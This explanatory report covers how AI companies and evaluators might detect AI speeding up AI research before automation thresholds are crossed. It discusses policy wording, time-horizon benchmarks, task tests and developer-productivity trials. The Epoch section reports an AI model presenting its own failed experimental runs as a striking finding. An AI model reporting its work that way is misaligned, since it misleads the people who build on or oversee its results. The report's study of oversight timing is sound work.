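# Detecting when AI speeds up AI research, before an automation threshold is crossed

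## What has to be detected, and why the timing matters

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. Anticipating this loop, some AI companies have included an automation threshold in their safety policies, which is a level of AI research automation, or of resulting speed-up, at which new measures apply.

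Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one such threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. A company that has promised to act on a doubling must notice it in time, but the rate of progress can't be measured directly. Staff may find that they finish their work sooner, but they also choose different work once they have better tools. Benchmark scores were already rising, so a further rise doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up. New data centres opening in the same months would have sped up progress anyway.

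Late detection leaves less time for safety work. AISI warns that speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test protections against them. Automation can also increase quickly. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a shift of that size could happen almost entirely between two reports. The policy also provides for an extra analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days don't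 begin until Anthropic has recognised the change.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Public discussion of AI "speeding up research" mixes at least four different quantities:

- Task speed-up is how much less time a given piece of work takes with AI than without it.
- Researcher uplift is the factor X at which AI help is worth as much as having all staff work X times faster at everything.
- The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, for example through better model designs or training methods.
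- The overall rate of progress is how fast a company's models gain capability per year, from research, computing power and everything else together.

They form a chain, and a gain usually shrinks as it moves down the chain. Renovating a flat shows why. A painter buys a sprayer that paints walls ten times faster than a roller. Rolling took half of the painter's 40 working hours. The rest went on filling, masking and cleaning up, which the sprayer doesn't speed up. The paint needs another 40 hours to dry, and the electrician and the kitchen fitter, who can't work around wet paint, need 80 hours more.

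| Quantity | Counterpart in the flat | With roller | With sprayer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | Putting paint on the walls | 20 hours | 2 hours | 10× |
| Researcher uplift | All of the painter's work | 40 hours | 22 hours | 1.8× |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Painted walls, drying included | 80 hours | 62 hours | 1.3× |
| Overall rate of progress | A flat ready to live in | 160 hours | 142 hours | 1.1× |

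The painter's tenfold gain is real, and the owner moves in about a tenth sooner.

AI companies lose part of their speedup in similar ways. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, points out that this does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that the researcher uplift from coding agents is more than 2×, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree with this calculation. The drying paint corresponds to experiments, because a researcher with a new idea must still wait for computing power to test it. The electrician and the kitchen fitter correspond to the growth of computing power, which AI help with research does not directly speed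 up. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the same point about the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have delivered a bomb in half the time.

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. A worked example in Anthropic's policy shows part of the reason. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3× and algorithms become 3× more efficient. Together, these improve models as much as 9× the computing power would. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×. If computing power still grows only 3× in that year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27×, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure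 of roughly 2.5 to 3 times the normal algorithmic rate and, using a simple economic model of research, estimates a researcher uplift of perhaps 10×, with wide uncertainty.

Part of that 10× arises because research, unlike the flat, gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, and faster research uses them up sooner. Cotra, who also works at METR, argues that uplift must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new speed of progress. This means that anyone trying to detect the change could see researcher uplift climb for months while the overall rate of progress stays level.

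### Faster staff and more staff

Cotra describes a 10× researcher uplift as a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and so thinks, reads, types and does everything else ten times faster. This is serial uplift, as opposed to parallel uplift, which would mean ten times as many researchers working at ordinary speed.

Making researchers ten times faster helps much more than hiring ten times as many. Much research is sequential because the result of one experiment determines the next, so extra staff cannot start on step ten while step one is still running. Larger teams also spend more of their time coordinating. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much as it has by hiring any number of people.

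The distinction complicates measurement because AI help mostly arrives in parallel form. As GovAI notes, companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, potentially adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. An engineer who supervises twenty agents has gained something like a team. To turn that into a researcher uplift, someone has to estimate how much faster the engineer would have had to work alone to achieve as much, which nobody observes. The same help will produce a larger figure if people are asked how many colleagues it replaces than if they are asked how much faster the engineer would need to be. A reported "10×" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question people were answering.

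### Indicators and their delay

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the overall rate of progress does, early enough to act on. A lagging indicator changes only after the faster research has happened. Detection lag is the time between a change in the rate of progress and when it appears in the data.

Any direct measurement of the overall rate of progress will lag, because estimating a rate requires several data points. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles on 1 January. It releases a model every four months, and its evaluators need two further releases to tell the faster rate from noise, so they can report the doubling in September at the earliest. By then the models have gained sixteen months' worth of progress at the old rate, and each month the company then spends on checking and argument adds another two.

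Task speed-ups and researcher uplift should be detectable sooner than a change in the overall rate of progress, because staff notice them while they work. But they are less direct measures of what the company has promised to act on. If a company's real constraint is computing power, coding could become ten times faster and its overall rate of progress would hardly change, so a threshold based on coding speed would give a false alarm. The overall rate is the quantity that matters, but measurements of it arrive late. Most disputes about how to detect acceleration are about how to balance early detection against measuring the overall rate directly.

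### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two routes to the threshold, and either is enough.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met once the models have this ability, even if the company has not replaced anyone.

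The other route is an increase in research speed, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". A policy needs this route because AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR (2026) objected that the overall argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed this possibility. A company could double its pace while its models were still far from able to replace its whole staff, and a test for replacement alone would miss the speedup.

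The speed route requires two conditions to hold together. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' aggregate capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to the research. Second, the doubling must plausibly be due in substantial part to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, such that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

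The word "expect" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met on a forecast, so in principle it can use leading indicators instead of waiting for progress to speed up. But someone has to decide when AI contributions became significant, and if the baseline period includes months when AI was already helping, the baseline will be too high and the doubling will be detected late. Using the fastest past period instead of the average also makes the threshold harder to meet, though it guards against mistaking an ordinary good year for a change in the underlying trend.

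The causal condition concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a rise in the overall rate caused by AI doing research work. Anthropic introduces the speed route as acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation, but its detailed definition requires only that a substantial contribution be "plausible", and it does not quantify "substantially". Under the detailed definition, evaluators do not have to prove that AI caused the doubling, but they must show that more computing power or more hiring does not plainly account for it.

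The confusion between researcher uplift and overall progress has also affected the policy's wording. Version 3.0, which Anthropic issued in February 2026, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out the ambiguity, and Anthropic acknowledged that the phrase could mean doubling either the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the definition. A footnote in the July text adds that the two are different because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Cotra estimates that the two readings differ by about a factor of five in researcher uplift, so a company could have passed one threshold long before the other.

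Even when a threshold is clearly worded, whether it has been crossed can be a close judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put the acceleration at about 2×, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×. Cotra takes this result to mean that the threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

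### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the researchers' position in 2024. This is parallel help, equivalent to one extra colleague per researcher, and it comes near the start of the chain. The definition does not require any change in the pace of progress, although OpenAI treats the milestone as a sign that self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate.

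For the upper level, "Critical", OpenAI explicitly names a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. OpenAI's speed condition is thus a fivefold speed-up over a fixed year that has to last, whereas Anthropic looks for a doubling relative to its own fastest extended period and accepts an expectation of one.

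That requirement builds a detection lag into the definition. If "several months" means three, a company that takes four weeks per generation will have gone through about three generations, or some fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, before the condition holds. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both indicators trigger too late, the leading one because it requires a model that already does AI research better than the best humans. That criticism of the leading indicator is fair if the goal is early warning, because agents that are good but fall short of the best humans could already speed up progress a great deal. METR found the same gap in Anthropic's February argument.

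OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the cybersecurity capabilities of the company's Astra model.

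## Tests of single research tasks, 2024 to 2026

The first plan for early warning was to give models tasks from AI research and see whether they failed. A model that can't set up a small training run or find a bug in an experiment is unlikely to be greatly speeding up a company whose staff do such work all day. Failure would therefore show that no large speed-up was near. A pass would prove much less, since research involves more than the tested tasks, but it would give the company a reason to look more closely.

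This reasoning holds only if the model fails because it lacks the ability, not because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. The speed-up must also depend on the ability that the test measures. A model can fail every test because it never finishes a task alone, and still help researchers work much faster.

### RE-Bench and the 2024 interviews

METR published one of the main early tests, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It consists of seven research engineering problems. In one, the participant speeds up a piece of code for graphics processors. In another, the participant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. METR collected 71 attempts of eight hours each from 61 human experts and ran AI agents on the same problems.

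Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times faster than people did, but they gained less from extra time. An evaluator who ran only the two-hour test would have concluded that AI had already overtaken the experts. Since research projects usually take weeks or months, the longer tests were the better guide to what agents could contribute.

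A few months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had asked eight AI researchers which parts of their work AI would take over first (Owen 2024, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). All eight expected engineering, such as coding and debugging, to drive automation over the following five years. They considered hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that these took little time compared with implementing the ideas. They disagreed widely about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years AI agents would run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language. One of the pessimists considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

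Owen then showed the researchers two sample tests. One required changing a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words in a text to each other, then retraining the model and measuring the result. The other required fixing faulty code for graphics processors. Six of the eight researchers expected that an AI able to solve such tests without help would automate a significant part of AI research, but their estimates of the time saved varied widely. One estimated that automating the kind of work in the first test would save 60% of working time, and another estimated "hours or days in a multi-month project". A researcher who saves 60% of the hours in a project finishes it 2.5 times as fast, while one who saves three days out of sixty works about 5% faster. The same perfect score could therefore mean a large researcher uplift or almost none, depending on whose work the test resembled.

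Eight people are a small sample, and most of them stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions. Their advice on test design is still useful, though. Five of them would have preferred tests of partial automation, in which AI helps a person, over tests of full automation, in which it must finish the job alone. Owen concluded that tests of full automation might be most useful for detecting an extreme outcome, the rapid and substantial automation of AI research. AI research may well reach Anthropic's threshold, a doubled rate of progress, before that happens.

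### How METR measures time horizons

A pass mark doesn't show how far a model is from passing, so METR developed a scale that covers tasks of many lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the scale and included RE-Bench among the tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

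METR first has people attempt the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates the length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls off as t increases. With β at 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would complete 75-minute tasks four times out of five. Both times are how long a person would need, and the model can take far less.

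*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that the more recent doublings may have been faster. An increase in that pace would be a natural warning sign if each doubling were equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of models improving at a constant rate could show rapid growth in time horizon through the easier range and slower growth after it.

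The human times are uncertain too. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for anyone watching the trend, since an error that affects all models equally cancels out. But if METR's longer tasks went to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

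### Saturation, November 2025 to early 2026

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability became saturated within a few months. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that all of these tests were close to saturation. In February 2026, it found that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out dangerous levels of autonomy in Claude Opus 4.6, and it relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead.

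Passing these tests did not mean that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. Anthropic could use the tests to show that a large speed-up was far off only while models failed them. Once models passed, the scores did not indicate how near a speed-up was, because a model that only just passes gets almost the same score as one that could do research ten times as difficult.

METR's scale had the same limit. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to the model nearly saturating the task suite, and adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated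 how long those take people instead of measuring it.

The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, a gap of more than three and a half doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace. Given this result, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 could have been barely longer than its predecessor's or far above the trend. To detect a doubled rate of progress, evaluators would have needed a much more precise measurement.

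Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but people have to be timed on them first. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. The new tasks might stay useful for only a few model generations. Changing the suite also makes comparisons with the past harder. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the trend held, but data for the earlier years, when progress was slower, can't always be collected again.

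### The harder tests of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They tested publicly available models on an enlarged suite that had more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that called for judgement.

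Two of the new tasks tested the judgement that AI research needs. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are informative because models still fail, but an expert has to score each answer by hand, and another expert might disagree. Training also works better on tasks that computers can check. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore overstate progress on the rest of research.

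*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports tests of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the models against the same requirements that its human employees have to meet. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of this quality from a human employee, and a colleague would still have had to find and fix every mistake.

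One failure shows why the missing 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment testing other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the code had run, a hurried reader would have seen a completed experiment with a striking result. In a research programme, an error like that does more harm than the loss of time on one task, because other people may build on the false finding.

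In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within a month, which a company counting only passed tasks would have missed because that count stayed at zero.

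In the same month that every model failed all of Epoch AI's tasks, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which casts doubt on the old assumption that failure rules out a speed-up. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI tested public models on an analyst's work, while METR assessed a company with unreleased models and many engineers. But both results can be true, because an agent that produces four-fifths of an acceptable piece of work can still save its supervisor a good deal of time. The five interviewees who asked for tests of partial automation had foreseen this. Tests of full automation had been too easy in February to rule anything out, and although Epoch AI's tests were hard enough for models to fail by November, failure no longer ruled out the speed-up that Anthropic had promised to act on.

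### Testing research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems and methods are worth pursuing. It matters for acceleration because a company with fast agents and poor ideas mostly gets more bad experiments. Taste is hard to test because nobody can look up the right answer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' agreement as a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. The study kept only the judgements made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs, each labelled with the preferred proposal. Human researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

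Random guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so 60% is only weak evidence of any taste, while the shortfall against the human estimate is much clearer. The benchmark is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only safety proposals written by a single model. The selection also removed the cases on which the experts disagreed, which may include the most original ideas. A model would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts even when it was right.

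*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later research, rather than expert labels, to evaluate AI research proposals. Six models read the literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals across four research areas, which the evaluators compared with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Because similarity to published work doesn't establish good taste, the evaluators also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which is evidence against the models having spotted opportunities that people overlooked.

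Others are more cautious about treating a difference from human choices as a deficit. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a research goal and current results and had them choose what to do next. They compared these choices with the future work that the human authors had proposed, without assuming the humans were right. Some of the models' differences from the human proposals were stable, and different models shared some of them. These results don't show whose directions were better, but they do raise the concern that if a company let many copies of similar models choose, the models might all pursue the same few directions.

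### From a task score to a company's rate of progress

Even a perfect test of research tasks would leave unmeasured most of the steps between faster tasks and faster overall progress. Evaluators have to give every model the same problem, a goal they can score, and the resources to reach it, which removes much of what slows a company down.

RE-Bench participants know exactly which number to improve. A researcher at an AI company often starts with a disappointing result and several possible explanations, and much of the work is finding the problem. One of Owen's interviewees said that code that runs but gives mathematically wrong results is much harder to fix than code that throws an error, and that an AI able to fix it would be far more useful. Another asked what to conclude when an agent reports that a new method failed, since either the method or the agent could be at fault. A person may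 have to repeat the work to find out, which would cancel out the time saved.

In a test, the computing power is also available from the start. Inside a company, an agent might prepare ten experiments a day when the available chips can run only two. Faster preparation then lengthens the queue, and the company gains only if someone gets better at choosing which two to run. Test designers usually make that choice beforehand by selecting problems that they know are worth solving and that fit the time available. Solving those problems therefore doesn't show whether a model would have picked them.

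Tests of single tasks also don't measure coordination, because each test gives one agent one problem, while a new model combines the work of many teams. Ten changes that each improve a training run separately may overlap or interfere when combined, and there are 45 pairs to check before any larger combinations.

Records of real use suggest a large gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam's benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also found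 that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmark trend.

Naam derived the long horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from direct tests, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Critics have also objected that staff sometimes give AI impossible tasks, which a benchmark would normally exclude, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data. These points do not easily account for a factor of 33. A model with a one-day horizon on a benchmark may not be able to take over a day of a researcher's work.

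Tests can also understate what AI can do, because they usually measure a model working alone, while a company can run thousands of agents, discard most of their output and have people correct the rest. A better estimate would weight each kind of work by how much of it a company does. Epoch AI made a start in 2026 with a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and it has invited corrections for tasks it missed or described wrongly. If the list were updated every few months, it could show which parts of the work people still have to do, but it would have to be combined with data on computing power to give a rate of progress.

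### The case that task tests still lead

The argument for keeping these tests is that they can give early evidence. A model must be able to do a piece of work before staff can hand that work over to it, and staff must hand it over before the company's progress can speed up. Evaluators can test a model as soon as it exists, while a survey is possible only after people have used it, and measuring the rate of progress requires several more models.

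Epoch AI saw this sequence on a small scale. It removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anthropic's record fits the same order. Its tests neared saturation in November 2025, and a year later METR assessed that the pace had roughly doubled. Time horizons gave a signal between those dates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

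One such sequence can't establish the lead time, and the tests did not predict when the speedup would come or how large it would be. METR (2025) had already noted significant disagreement about what measurements of AI research ability imply for the pace of progress. People could cite the saturated scores of November 2025 whether they expected a doubling soon or only after years of delay.

How early these tests give warning also depends on who runs them and when. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that its capacity is limited, so it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model. The page covers public models, but a company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. Outsiders may therefore see test results only after the speed-up has begun. The company can avoid most of this delay by testing each model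 before its staff start using it, and by recording both whether the model's work passes and how much human correction it needs.

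## Controlled trials of developer speed, 2025 to early 2026

Measuring how much time a model saves its users requires timing people at work with and without it, because the model's test scores don't measure this. Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in skill or in the work they take on. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing where AI is allowed, so that the AI and non-AI conditions are otherwise alike on average.

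*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Earlier studies had found that AI made developers considerably faster, but each had a weakness. In one, developers with AI wrote a very basic web server 56% faster, but that exercise probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Others counted lines of code or finished submissions, which can increase without anyone getting more done, since AI code may be wordier and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. METR wanted to use real work, with the tasks settled before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

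### The trial of early 2025

The 16 participants were experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. On average they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take longer than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.

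For each task, METR simulated a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions and a few unusually fast developers couldn't skew the result.

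To separate the effect of AI from the difficulty of the tasks, METR fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. For tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. The coin flips put slightly harder tasks on the AI side, and a plain comparison of average times showed tasks taking 34% longer with AI. Correcting for the forecasts reduced the figure to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

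A task that would take an hour without AI took the developers about 71 minutes with it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have brought the same task down to 48 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the effect of the AI.

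### Why the developers were slower

The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The size and age of the projects made it harder for AI to edit them correctly. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt that he then discarded. Finally, AI lacked undocumented knowledge, such as that an odd-looking line had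 to stay because older data depended on it.

The evidence counted against six other explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly used the best models of the time, and the recordings showed only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks. The slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' self-reported times for the same tasks, so errors in self-reporting don't explain it.

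The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. Developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI, though those who thought so were slowed down less than the others. They may also have accepted working more slowly because it was easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and some said work took less effort with AI. Developers may have misjudged their speed partly because they felt less tired and took that as a sign of productivity.

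Many readers attributed the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI tools. Willison (2025), a programmer, argued in a blog post that these tools take much longer to learn than people expect. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the only one then known to have over 50 hours' experience with it was faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these. The evidence for a learning curve weakened when a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he'd had more than 100 hours of practice before the trial. Counting both developers, the speed-up among the most practised users falls from about 25% to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question either way.

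A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* (2026), assumed that trials of AI assistance differ from one another about as much as repeated trials in medicine and economics do. On that assumption, there is still a 66–79% probability of a slowdown on average across settings, but a new trial could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more. The range is wide partly because a single trial can't show how much trials differ, so an estimate of that variation had to come from other fields. METR's interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty within its own set-up, not what would happen with other people and projects.

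### What the result means for an AI company

The 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Like the developers in the trial, they are experienced and share a large body of code, but much research code is new, and some of it only has to work for one experiment. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Researchers at AI companies may also have better models than the public has and more practice using them.

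Participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When METR published the results in July, they therefore described tools that were already out of date.

The gap between perceived and measured speed is the more worrying finding for detecting acceleration, because companies ask their staff how much AI helps. These developers felt about 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If a company's researchers did the same, a reported doubling of speed would be an actual gain of about a third. But the factor may well be smaller for larger speedups, since people are less likely to wrongly believe they finished a week's work in an afternoon than to misjudge an hour's work by twenty minutes.

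### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. The results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* by Becker, Rush and colleagues.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
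|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up in about half a year, but gave the new developers almost no speed-up. Both later intervals include zero. METR (2026) warned that its central estimate was "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

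The main problem was that a growing share of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. After the first trial, one participant had said that he was unlikely to join another for the same reason. Among those who took part in the second, 30% to 50% said that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes that this contributed, but that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

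A small example shows how much withheld tasks can distort a trial's result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each. If the developer submits only the six, the trial doesn't measure most of the gain. If a better model then cuts the four withheld tasks and two of the other six to half an hour each, the developer holds back six tasks and submits the remaining four.

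| Model and tasks counted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, all ten tasks | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| Older model, the six submitted | 60 | 54 | 10% |
| Better model, all ten tasks | 100 | 39 | 61% |
| Better model, the four submitted | 40 | 36 | 10% |

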